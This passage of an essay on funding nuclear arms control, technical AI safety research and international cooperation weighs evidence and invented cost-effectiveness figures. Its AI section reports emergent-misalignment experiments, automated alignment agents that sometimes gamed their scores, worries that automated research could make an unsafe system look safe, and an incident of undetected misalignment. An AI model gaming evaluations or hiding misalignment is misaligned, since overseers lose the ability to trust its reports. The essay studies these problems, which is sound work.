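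The evaluators' findings do not show that the $100.8 million was wasted. Treaties might have collapsed faster without it, and the evaluators could not observe what would have happened in that case. The MacArthur Foundation warns that applying the report to the whole field, or to grantees' work in general, would be a misuse of it. A realistic benefit might also have been too small to detect. The worked example of impact per dollar assumed that $30 million would cut nuclear risk by 1%. At that rate, MacArthur's money would have cut the risk by about 3%, for instance from 1% a year to 0.97%. Interviews and legislative records could not confirm or rule out a change that small.

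MacArthur nevertheless chose to leave the field. Its *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explains that staff could not see how to reach their goals in the time they had set, a reason that is less relevant to a donor with smaller goals. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* reports the results of the closing grants. These mostly concern the health of the field: more diverse organisations, and progress by core groups in finding new funders. They don't show whether nuclear war became less likely.

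One defence of this funding is that it should be judged across the whole field rather than programme by programme. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, calls arms control the greatest unacknowledged success of the Cold War and says philanthropy was central to it. He points out that the theory of arms control came largely from universities, and he credits arms control with producing treaties and deep cuts in arsenals and with preventing nuclear tests and explosions. MacArthur helped to fund his book on the subject, so he is not a neutral judge. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker at Carnegie, told Open Philanthropy (2014) that research outside government had also shaped the theory of deterrence. If Krepon and Robichaud are right, a few large successes could justify decades of grants that achieved little. But the same reasoning could be used to excuse almost any run of failures, so a donor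 should ask what kind of success a new grant might lead to and how often that has happened before.

### Greenwood's challenge

All of these grants rest on the assumption that agreements between states change what states do. Ted Greenwood argued in 1986 that arms control had never stopped the United States from making a technical change it wanted and was able to make. He allowed that the SALT II agreement may have held back Soviet programmes by limiting how many independently aimed warheads the Soviet Union could put on its existing missiles. He considered the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, Tomasik reports, although it too restricted one use of a known technology and did not limit technical development.

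Greenwood's claim is hard to refute because of its first condition. Governments rarely agree to give up a weapon they badly want, so whenever an agreement stops one, a sceptic can answer that the government had lost interest. Sometimes that will be true. But a government may lose interest because its rival agrees to stop as well, and then the agreement deserves some of the credit.

Tomasik himself gives a more direct reply, counting the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes. These bans show that states can give up whole classes of weapon, but a sceptic could say that armies found those weapons less useful than nuclear ones.

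Even if Greenwood was right, his claim covers only part of what donors fund. Nunn-Lugar paid to guard and destroy existing weapons, with the cooperation of the countries that owned them, and didn't try to prevent new inventions. Hotlines and agreements to give notice of missile tests don't restrict technology either. His argument counts most against grants for treaties that would stop a great power from developing a weapon it wants, which is one reason to expect less from those grants.

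Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear technology in return. We can't judge the treaty's effect just by how few countries have nuclear weapons today, because countries that never wanted a bomb had the least reason not to sign. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore exaggerate its effect. A fair test has to compare countries with similar enemies, alliances and technical ability, and countries such as India, Israel or Pakistan have few close matches.

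The treaty's value is also different from the value of a grant. Even if the treaty has kept ten countries from building weapons, governments negotiated it and pay for its inspectors, so a donor's next $1 million would only slightly improve how well it works. The treaty's past success makes it worth protecting, but MacArthur's experience after 2017 gives reason to doubt that outsiders can protect it.

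### Limiting a war that has started

If donors can do little to prevent nuclear war, they might do more by keeping a small one from growing. Ruhl argues for this because a nuclear war's harm grows faster than its size. A large country could survive a few explosions, with help from its undamaged regions, but an all-out war could destroy the governments and industries that recovery depends on, and perhaps harvests elsewhere. A 1979 US government study cited by Coefficient Giving estimated that an all-out war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Russians within 30 days. Arsenals have shrunk since then, but those figures leave out any later famine.

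Suppose, for illustration, that a limited nuclear war kills 1 million people, an all-out war kills 1 billion, and one limited war in ten becomes an all-out one. Each first use of a nuclear weapon then leads to about 101 million deaths on average, 99% of them from wars that escalate. A donor could reduce expected deaths by about 10% by cutting either the chance of first use by a tenth or the chance of escalation from 10% to 9%.

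In this example, limiting escalation is about as valuable as preventing war, so Ruhl's case for giving it extra money depends on how little it receives. If returns diminish and both are about equally tractable, the next dollar does more good in whichever gets less funding. James Scouras, a nuclear risk scholar who reviewed Ruhl's report, agrees that the United States and its allies have relied too heavily on deterrence and prepared too little for its failure.

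Ruhl says that nobody knows how tractable escalation control is. A hotline helps only if it survives the first explosions and leaders believe what they hear on it. He considers several reasons for the lack of funding, including that donors may think the work is dangerous. Leaders who believe they can keep a nuclear war small may be more willing to start one. In the example above, a project that cut the chance of escalation by a tenth would do more harm than good if it also made first use more than about 11% likelier. A secure line between leaders seems less likely to have that effect than new plans for fighting limited nuclear wars, so the danger is more a reason to choose projects carefully than to avoid the whole field.

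Another, more general reason not to put all the money into prevention is that experts can rarely test their theories, as Ruhl notes. They disagree even about whether a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would be desirable. Ruhl recommends spreading money across strategies that could fail for different reasons. Most of the money would still go to prevention, which also avoids the deaths in wars that would have stayed small.

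### How tractable is the work now?

Conditions are worse now than when Nunn-Lugar or New START passed. Gienapp and colleagues already considered the treaty system much weaker in 2020 than in 2015. New START's expiry in February 2026 ended the main policy success that Hewlett's grantees had campaigned for. The treaty was useful for the years of limits and inspections it provided, but a donor should not count it as a permanent reduction in risk.

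A replacement would be harder to negotiate because China is building up its arsenal. Scouras explains that American forces large enough to deter either Russia or China may not deter a joint attack. If the United States builds enough weapons to match the two combined, each will face an opponent with far more weapons than it has. A treaty between Washington and Moscow alone would not solve this, and Ruhl thinks nobody yet knows how to keep deterrence stable among three large nuclear powers.

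Gienapp and colleagues thought outside groups had their best chance of influencing the treaty system through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because these groups have an established role in its review conferences. But the conferences decide by consensus, so even if a group persuaded almost every government, a single one could still block the result.

Work on surplus nuclear material depends less on a new treaty. By 2013, Russia had diluted 500 tons of weapons uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel under an agreement between the two countries. Both have declared additional uranium and plutonium surplus to their military needs, but by 2020 neither had taken significant steps to dispose of it. Japan had said it would reduce its plutonium stocks. New types of reactor could spread nuclear technology to many more countries, and the evaluators thought donors could help write rules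 for these reactors before that happens.

Carter's study was ready when the Soviet Union began to collapse because foundations had funded such research for years, and Hewlett's grantees had a campaign ready when a president wanted a treaty. If donors wait for relations to improve before giving, the experts may have left the field. Funding them in the meantime gives a donor a chance of influence at some unknown date. The value of that grant is the probability that an opportunity will arise, multiplied by the share of the result that governments would not have achieved without help.

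## What does money for technical AI safety research buy?

Technical AI safety research has made measurable progress on faults that researchers already know how to test for. There is much less evidence that donor-funded research changes what AI companies do, or that it produces methods the companies would not soon have found themselves.

### From a grant to a lower risk

A research grant lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe only if four things are true. The researchers find something useful. It works on the most capable models as well as on the small ones that outside teams can afford to train. Developers adopt it. And without the grant, developers would have gotten it later or never.

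These conditions multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 million grant has a 20% chance of producing a useful method, which has a 50% chance of working on frontier models and then a 30% chance of adoption. Suppose also that a quarter of the benefit would not have come without the grant:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.0075

If the method would cut a 5% existential risk by a hundredth, or 5 basis points, the grant removes 0.0375 basis points on average. That is about 38 basis points per $1 billion, not far from the 50 in the earlier worked example. But if each of the four numbers is double what it should be, the result is 16 times too high.

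Research on "emergent misalignment" has made quick progress on the first two conditions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) well-behaved models on computer code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Secure code did not have this effect, nor did insecure code presented as teaching material. Such experiments need only models that the public can fine-tune, so donors can fund them outside AI companies.

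Other researchers have since studied how widespread the problem is and how to remedy it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Stopping the fine-tuning early usually prevented it and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Another remedy, steering, adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised one model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and steering it towards honesty lowered the rate to 21–24%.

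These are real gains within about a year, but the second remedy is only partial. The link with size also means that the experiments donors fund on small models may miss faults that appear only in large ones. The threshold is uncertain, since Betley and colleagues saw a strong effect in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### The August 2026 experiment

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this kind of research. Two of its three authors work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team chose ten faults that already have public tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests.

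For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They could repeat this for up to 48 hours and see one another's results. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

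The agents had to do well on three to five tests at once, because their overall score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each fault, they also kept one test hidden from the agents.

The leading method beat the original model on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports in its summary of the experiment that 26% to 96% of the gap was closed, depending on the fault.

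Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the researchers' proposals on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas. But the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably did well by luck. In Anthropic's summary, the agents' method closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average across proposals. The agents' method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

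In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning attempt used about 2,400 training examples. So the procedure can work on a frontier model, at least for these ten faults, although Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

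### Do developers use the results?

AI control is probably the clearest case of donor-funded work that has spread. The British government's AI Security Institute took it up after Redwood Research did, and Chen and colleagues propose using automated agents to search for better control methods. Other researchers find the idea useful, but that is weaker evidence than a company relying on it would be.

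Developers do change their practices after a visible failure. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without attacking something off limits. But an incident prompted that change, so a donor can't take credit for it.

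Timing is even harder to establish, because nobody can observe when a company would have found a method without help. As with the Nunn-Lugar programme, a donor who only speeds up the work deserves much less credit, unless dangerous systems arrive before the company would have found the method itself.

### What automation does to a donor's dollar

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while each of their agents cost about $4 an hour to run. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, and paying one person for eight hours costs $1,200. The $4 excludes the cost of the processors used for training. Still, a donor should hesitate to pay people to search for fixes to faults that already have good tests. Human direction also did not help much, since 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own.

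The agents depended on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though this was a single trial. The agents can work only on faults that someone can measure, and they needed several good tests because methods developed against only one did not generalise.

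The shortage may therefore move from ideas to evaluation. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They start from the fact that researchers can't safely release an advanced system and wait to see whether it does serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. People are often bad at such judgements, so agents trained on human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice and keep the ones they miss.

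Researchers then have to combine the evidence. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three will miss it one time in 1,000 if they fail independently, but one time in ten if they all fail for the same reason. AI agents with the same training are more likely to make the same mistakes, and they can produce far more studies than people can check.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts at measurable tasks, which is fairly reassuring. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and only one reached the top three for the fault it addressed. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Bowkis and colleagues' worry also applies mainly to questions without a score, such as whether a body of evidence justifies releasing a system.

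Computing power could also become scarce. Some faults may appear only after a system has worked on a task for days, so testing each fix would take long, expensive runs. At the rates above, $1 million buys about 6,700 hours from human researchers or 250,000 from agents, but the agents' time is worth little without good tests and enough processors. Grants for new tests, independent checks and computing time may therefore become more valuable as agents get cheaper.

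### Training programmes

Many donors fund programmes that bring new people into the field. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published estimates of what several such programmes achieve, measured in quality-adjusted research years. It also estimated the value of paying a talented researcher directly.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
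| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
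| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event ranks first because it cost about $15 per participant and drew many established researchers. The model assumes that attending shifted their later research very slightly towards safety. Atlas ranks last largely because it cost so much per participant. Its students were also young and would start their research relatively late. Adjusting for delay, productivity at different ages and people leaving the field reduced Atlas's estimated benefit from 3,100 research years to 43.

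The Center counts one year of a scientist's work as 84 years because it assumed the programme would pick someone ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher, working on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one. Multiplying these factors gives 100, which discounting reduced to 84. The Center counts a professor as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of a scientist.

Readers questioned where such numbers came from. Estimates of how much events changed participants' research relied on the impressions of people familiar with the programmes, and one critic couldn't tell what those impressions were based on. The Center agreed that surveying participants before and after would be better. It described most of the inputs as quick guesses, and calculated that switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change a result by a factor of 1,000. It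 also judged the relevance of research topics itself, although it had run some of the programmes.

The comparisons between similar programmes are more reliable than the totals. The Center estimated that cost per participant varied by a factor of about 20 across the three conference programmes, but their effect on what most participants studied varied by a factor of only about 2. But a donor couldn't buy 29,000 research years by funding 190 more social events, because the same people would keep coming.

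Automation could also change the ranking. The Center assumed that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. The yearly loss should be larger if AI agents will do much of the research before today's undergraduates finish their doctorates. If it is very large, the university student group ranks first among the student programmes, because some of its members are already doing PhDs.

### Objections to funding the research

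Critics worry that safety work also helps companies build more powerful AI. In the best-documented example, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor. According to Campos and Schiff, Thiel became the company's first investor. Research itself can have a similar effect if, as Dickens argued, it makes AI easier to sell. Chen and colleagues' agents could presumably work to raise capability scores as well as safety scores.

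Defenders can plausibly reply that companies already search hard for anything that improves their products, so a small outside grant speeds them up very little. By the same reasoning, a grant deserves less credit for a safety method that also improves the product, since the company would probably have found it anyway. Work with little commercial value, such as testing whether a model would sabotage its own overseers, is less likely to speed companies up or to produce something they would have found themselves.

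Companies also pay for safety research. Anthropic has a blog devoted to its own alignment studies, and customers would complain about several of the ten faults in the August experiment, such as false claims and leaks of private information. Independent checks remain a better use of a donor's money. In that experiment, Claude models did the research and also checked it for cheating, and Anthropic, which makes them, has an interest in the result. Because Chen and colleagues released their code, a donor could pay an independent group to repeat the experiment with different tests.

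A harder problem is that competition may keep companies from using a safety method that works. Research can help by finding methods that sacrifice less performance. A company that fine-tunes its model through another firm's service often can't stop the training early, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that slower training removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A company might accept that loss even if it would refuse a larger one.

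Regulation could also force companies to adopt safety measures. Founders Pledge reports that the European Union's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026. In June, President Trump ordered the US government to test frontier models for hacking ability before release. Testing doesn't oblige a company to adopt any particular remedy, though a bad result could make a release harder to justify. But if research shows that no known method makes a system safe, the only remedy is delay, and a company that expects its rivals to continue may not agree to wait.

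### Why there is no GiveWell for AI safety

GiveWell can rank health charities because researchers have measured the effects of many of their programmes. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked for similar figures for AI safety, such as how much a $10 million donation would reduce extinction risk. Michael Dickens answered that nobody could produce such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Anyone could make a rough estimate, he said, but readers would disagree about the inputs, and changing them would greatly change the result. He still thought people should attempt more of these estimates.

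The speed of the field is another obstacle. Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell before funding AI safety at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that GiveWell can use a trial that took eight years, which is longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. A line of AI research can go out of fashion much sooner. She also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates.

There are social reasons as well. A staff member at Manifund, a platform where people fund projects directly, said that the field is small and close-knit, so publishing criticism of a group takes a thick skin. Large funders have little to gain from publishing their analyses because they can show them to their donors. By April 2026, Manifund had published one cost-effectiveness study, which covered people who make YouTube videos about AI safety.

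Longview Philanthropy investigates grants one at a time. Its staff ask what would happen without the money, how good the key people are, what similar work has achieved and how the grant could do harm. Longview recommends a grant only if at least two staff members consider it exceptional. The donor receives a written report with the best case against the grant and predictions of its results. After the grant, staff ask whether they would make it again.

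Large donors get much more information than the public does. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, but Longview offers the fund's report only to people considering gifts above $100,000. Longview says privacy lets the fund support confidential or unusually risky projects, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the fund's choices.

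Townsend had access to some of the private material in 2023. He found that Longview had no single measure of benefit and no fixed standard that a grant had to meet. Staff ranked the available grants informally and funded those at the top, which Townsend thought reasonable for a funder that made few grants. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it considered renewing a grant. Townsend checked one set of forecasts against public information and found the grantee had done at least as well as Longview predicted. But he could not say whether an extra dollar would do more good in Longview's public fund or in its closest rival, the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed.

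## By what criteria can international cooperation be judged as a cause?

Donors can judge international cooperation only by what it prevents. Better relations between great powers could lower the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons at once, so the cause looks very large. But governments already employ thousands of people to manage those relations, and private donors have little influence over them. The best opportunities are probably narrow projects that few others fund, such as unofficial talks between experts from rival countries.

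### Adding up the effects

Ord treats great-power war as a risk factor, a condition that raises existential risk even if it isn't an existential catastrophe itself. Tse (2018) compares it with tobacco. Smoking leads to several fatal diseases, so a campaign against it can prevent several kinds of death.

Ord measures a risk factor by how much lower total existential risk over the next century would be without it. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview, he guessed that removing any chance of great-power war would cut the total by about a tenth. He puts the total at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points, which is about 17 times his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear weapons.

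No grant will abolish great-power war, but a donor can use the same idea for a small improvement:

fall in total risk = change in cooperation × (effect on AI risk + effect on pandemic risk + effect on nuclear risk + …)

Each effect is how much that risk falls for one unit of extra cooperation. In the table below, one unit means completely removing the threat of great-power war. The risk estimates are Ord's, but the proportional cuts are invented so that the total reduction equals his 167 basis points.

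| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next century | Assumed cut without great-power war | Basis points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 18% | 60 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 70% | 7 |
| Total | | | 167 |

Cooperation reduces the risk from AI by the smallest proportion, but AI still accounts for 60% of the benefit because it is by far the largest risk. A donor who thinks the risk from AI is low therefore has much less reason to fund cooperation as a way of preventing existential catastrophe.

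Nobody knows whether $1 million spent on international cooperation would remove a ten-thousandth of the threat of great-power war, a millionth or none of it. If it removed a ten-thousandth, total risk would fall by about 0.017 basis points, or 17 basis points per $1 billion. In the earlier worked example, the figures per $1 billion were 50 for AI safety research and 3.3 for nuclear work.

Risk factors can overlap, so donors also can't simply add them together. Ord guesses that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points of existential risk, largely by straining relations within and between countries. Some of that strain may be the same tension that could lead to war. A donor who credits diplomacy with the whole benefit of preventing war, and climate work with the whole benefit of preventing climate change, will count any shared risk twice.

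The size of a risk factor can also change quickly. In a later update to his book, Ord said that nuclear war had seemed like a forgotten menace when he wrote it, but that the chance of one starting had since risen.

### Six criteria

Importance, tractability and neglectedness need some changes for a cause that works through other causes. A donor can judge a cooperation project by six criteria:

- Scale across risks is the sum of the project's effects on each risk. It combines the usual idea of importance with Ord's risk factors.
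- Tractability for a private donor is how far a grant could change what governments do. The standard definition covers extra resources of any kind, but in this cause governments usually have to take the final step.
- Neglectedness has to take account of similar work by states and the United Nations, as well as by philanthropists.
- Direction of effect is whether the project is more likely to lower risk than to raise it. Published assessments of great-power conflict discuss this at length.
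- A definite project has an organisation, a budget and a particular decision it could influence.
- Measurable progress means that a donor could tell within a few years whether the project was on course.

The requirements for a definite project and measurable progress are inferences, not parts of a published framework. The project should be definite because general calls for cooperation give a donor nothing to fund. Progress should be measurable because that provides the kind of intermediate goal that Coefficient Giving relies on.

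### How dangerous is rivalry between great powers?

The most detailed case for cooperation as a cause concerns conflict among the United States, China, Russia and India. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* combines three models of how often major wars happen. One uses the historical rate of about two per century, another assumes war sizes follow a distribution with a few enormous wars, and a third assumes the risk fell after 1945. Founders Pledge weighted the models by how convincing it found them and estimated a one-in-three chance that a war at least as large as the Second World War will happen in the next 100 years.

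80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* also puts the chance at one in three, but for any war between great powers before 2050. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.3% a year, compared with 0.4% for the Founders Pledge estimate. Both can be right because most wars stay small. In a data set of 95 wars between states since 1816, the median war killed 8,000 people in battle, but a few huge wars raised the average to 334,000. The assessments are not fully independent, since 80,000 Hours draws on modelling by the researcher who wrote the Founders Pledge report.

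The chance that such a war would end humanity's prospects is much harder to estimate. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a model to past wars that implies at least a one in 3,300 chance of extinction from any given war. With 50 wars in a century, the total would be about 1.5%. 80,000 Hours considers that too high, because the model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times as large as the Second World War. Adding up guesses for particular kinds of weapon gives only about 0.025%. 80,000 Hours settled on 0.025% to 1% for extinction, then roughly doubled this to include wars that permanently damage humanity's prospects in other ways, which gave a 40-fold range of 0.05% to 2%.

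That range covers only what a war would do directly. Hostility can also be dangerous in peacetime, when governments rush to develop weapons or refuse to work together on other threats. In 2022, for example, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States over a dispute about Taiwan. Founders Pledge traced five routes to catastrophe:

- a global danger that states fail to manage together
- an accident or misuse of new technology
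- nuclear war
- permanent totalitarian rule
- a war that leaves survivors too weak to withstand a later disaster

In its model, most of the risk comes from failed cooperation and new technology, although the model relies on subjective probabilities. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* suggests that competition leads governments to race for military superiority, suspect their rivals' intentions and build secretive bureaucracies, each of which may raise existential risk.

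Founders Pledge concludes that donors should look for research and diplomacy on emerging technologies, and considers unofficial dialogues especially promising. 80,000 Hours ranks great-power conflict among the most pressing problems, but thinks most people would do more good by working on a specific risk. Both assessments support the cause's importance more strongly than its tractability.

### When do states cooperate?

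A donor has to consider whether governments would have a reason to keep an agreement. Xiao's *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* explains how scholars of international relations approach this question.

Realists doubt that lasting cooperation is possible. They argue that because no authority stands above states, each government has to protect itself and so cares about relative gains, meaning how much it benefits compared with its rivals. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 units to one state and 8 to its rival. If the first state considers only its own benefit, it will sign. But if it subtracts two units for every unit by which its rival gains more, the agreement is worth 5 − (2 × 3) = −1 to it, and it will refuse.

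Realists also expect states to cheat. They often describe agreements as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons but kept developing them for decades, and the treaty has no inspectorate that could have caught it. Tomasik counted this ban among the successes of arms control, but the Soviet programme makes it a much weaker example.

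Neoliberal institutionalists reply that states deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish the other for cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 3 units a year when both sides comply, 5 a year while it cheats undetected, and 1 a year after its rival discovers the cheating and the agreement collapses. Let d be the weight it gives to next year's gains compared with this year's, and n the number of years before inspectors catch it. The state does at least as well by complying if:

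dⁿ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

If inspectors need one year to detect cheating, a state will comply as long as it values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. If they need three years, it must value next year's gains at least about 79% as much. Faster verification therefore makes agreements possible between less patient governments. It helps only if other states respond to what inspectors find, and it may not be enough if a short period of cheating would give one side a permanent advantage.

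A change in relative power can undermine even a well-verified agreement. 80,000 Hours describes this as a central problem between the United States and China. If China's economy keeps growing faster than America's, a bargain both countries accept today may later seem unfair to China, so the United States may hesitate to make one it expects China to reopen.

Constructivists, a third school, think governments can change their idea of the national interest. Great powers once considered colonies essential to their interests, and few do now. Xiao also credits a moral taboo with helping produce the treaty against chemical weapons. Changes like these can make cooperation much easier, but they may take too long for a donor to plan around.

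Xiao suggests looking for measures that limit states' economic and military power as little as possible. By that standard, governments should be more willing to accept a crisis hotline than to abolish nuclear weapons. This fits the nuclear record, in which donors had more success with modest decisions that governments were already considering than with ambitious treaties.

Economists who study global public goods add another way to tell when cooperation is needed. A global public good, such as the absence of smallpox, benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay. Each government is therefore tempted to leave the cost to others. How much that matters depends on how their efforts combine:

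Best shot: level of protection = largest effort by any one country

Weakest link: level of protection = smallest effort by any one country

Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one capable country can protect everyone. A donor may do more good on such a problem by funding technical work in the most capable country than by seeking a treaty. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because an outbreak anywhere could have spread. For problems of this kind, helping the least prepared country does the most good, and another meeting among countries that are already careful may achieve nothing.

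Even weakest-link problems can be tractable when every country gains. The economist Scott Barrett estimated that the benefits of eradicating smallpox were 159 times the costs. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out and compensated countries with less reason to join. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which had no penalty for leaving.

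In 2021, a contributor to an online forum used this theory to argue for cooperation on AI and engineered pandemics. Both seemed to be weakest-link problems, since one reckless project could harm everyone. The contributor thought that better cooperation could prevent at least one in 20 existential catastrophes from these two sources. On Ord's estimates, that would reduce existential risk by about 0.67 percentage points. The "one in 20" was an intuition, and the contributor did not estimate what the cooperation would cost.

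The classification can also be disputed. If the first developer of a very powerful AI system could use it to protect everyone from later ones, AI safety would be a best-shot problem and technical research would matter more. A device that could quickly make a vaccine against any virus would similarly change how pandemics are classified.

A reader working on AI governance made the more practical objection that people worried about existential risk already favour cooperation, but that it is hard to know what would help beyond writing more papers about how desirable it is. This difficulty applies to the contributor's own example, a $1 billion campaign to buy all the advertising time in an American football final and encourage voters to write to their representatives about AI. The contributor had worked out the price of the advertisements, but not how likely they were to produce a treaty.

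### Two projects compared

The objection is weaker against projects that a donor can already fund. For example, a grant of $250,000, about what Founders Pledge paid to start Pacific Forum's dialogue, could fund an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and nuclear weapons. A grant of the same size could instead support the IAEA's nuclear inspectors with satellite analysis and training.

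The dialogue has a much larger scale. On Ord's figures, AI and nuclear weapons together carry a 10.1% existential risk, while the inspectors can affect at most the 0.1% from nuclear weapons. To reduce existential risk equally, the inspection grant would have to cut the risk it addresses by a proportion about 100 times as large. As in the earlier worked example, the dialogue's advantage shrinks for a donor who counts only people alive today.

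The inspection grant is probably more tractable. The IAEA already has inspectors and a procedure for using evidence, so an analyst's finding can go directly to people whose job is to act on it. Participants in the dialogue would first have to persuade their own governments. States also have more reason to comply if inspectors detect cheating sooner, although one small grant might not speed up detection noticeably.

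Neglectedness depends on how broadly a donor defines the work. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 13,000 people work on the most relevant parts of great-power conflict, nearly all of them in the US government. Including other countries could double or triple the total. The forum contributor added up organisations' budgets and doubled the result to estimate that work on cooperation over AI and pandemics received about $114 million a year. Unofficial diplomacy involving the United States receives only $1–4 million a year from philanthropy, according to Founders Pledge.

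A $250,000 grant would therefore increase philanthropic funding for that kind of diplomacy by 6% to 25%. It would equal about 0.3% of the roughly $90 million a year that one US State Department programme spends on preventing the spread of dangerous weapons. But if a donor judges neglectedness only by the funding for this diplomacy, their estimate of scale can include only what the talks themselves could achieve.

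Either grant could backfire. Specialists disagree about basic questions, such as when deterrence works and whether closer economic and diplomatic ties make war less likely. A dialogue partly avoids this problem because it doesn't commit either government to a policy, but participants might mislead each other or misread an unofficial remark. The inspection grant seems safer. An analyst could worsen a crisis by wrongly accusing a country of hiding a nuclear plant, but the IAEA's other checks should make that error less likely.

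It is less clear whether larger projects would help or harm. Stronger global institutions could help prevent a war that leaves one dictatorship in control of the world, but if they became too strong, they could lead to a world government that nobody could remove. Funders therefore have reason to examine how much power a project would concentrate, though this hardly applies to a workshop or a small dialogue.

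Both grants can fund specific projects. Founders Pledge lists the Institute for Security and Technology and Pacific Forum among the groups it supports to strengthen diplomatic channels. Besides checking that a group is capable, a donor should ask which officials will hear about the talks and which decision the talks might change. The goal should be something participants could draft, such as an agreement on whom to call if a military AI system malfunctions, rather than a vague aim like improving relations between the United States and China.

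80,000 Hours illustrates the final result with an imaginary "tension metre" that would rise and fall with hostility between great powers. Forecasts are the nearest real substitute, but they are far too coarse to show the effect of a single grant. In March 2023, Metaculus users put the chance of a third world war before 2050 at 20%. A grant that removed one ten-thousandth of that risk would lower it to 19.998%.

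Donors can track earlier steps instead. For the inspection grant, they could count the analyses inspectors used and measure how long inspectors took to resolve a suspicion. For the dialogue, they could check whether current officials attended, whether either government adopted a proposal and whether anyone used the contacts in a crisis. A year without a crisis would be hard to interpret, because the contacts may be valuable even if no one has needed them yet.

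On these criteria, the dialogue is the better choice for a donor who shares Ord's view of the risks and can accept a high chance of achieving nothing. The inspection grant suits a donor who gives more weight to nuclear war or wants evidence that the money was useful. The dialogue's advantage comes mostly from its possible effect on AI, so that advantage would disappear if the dialogue covered only nuclear weapons and influenced nothing else.

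### Broad or targeted work?

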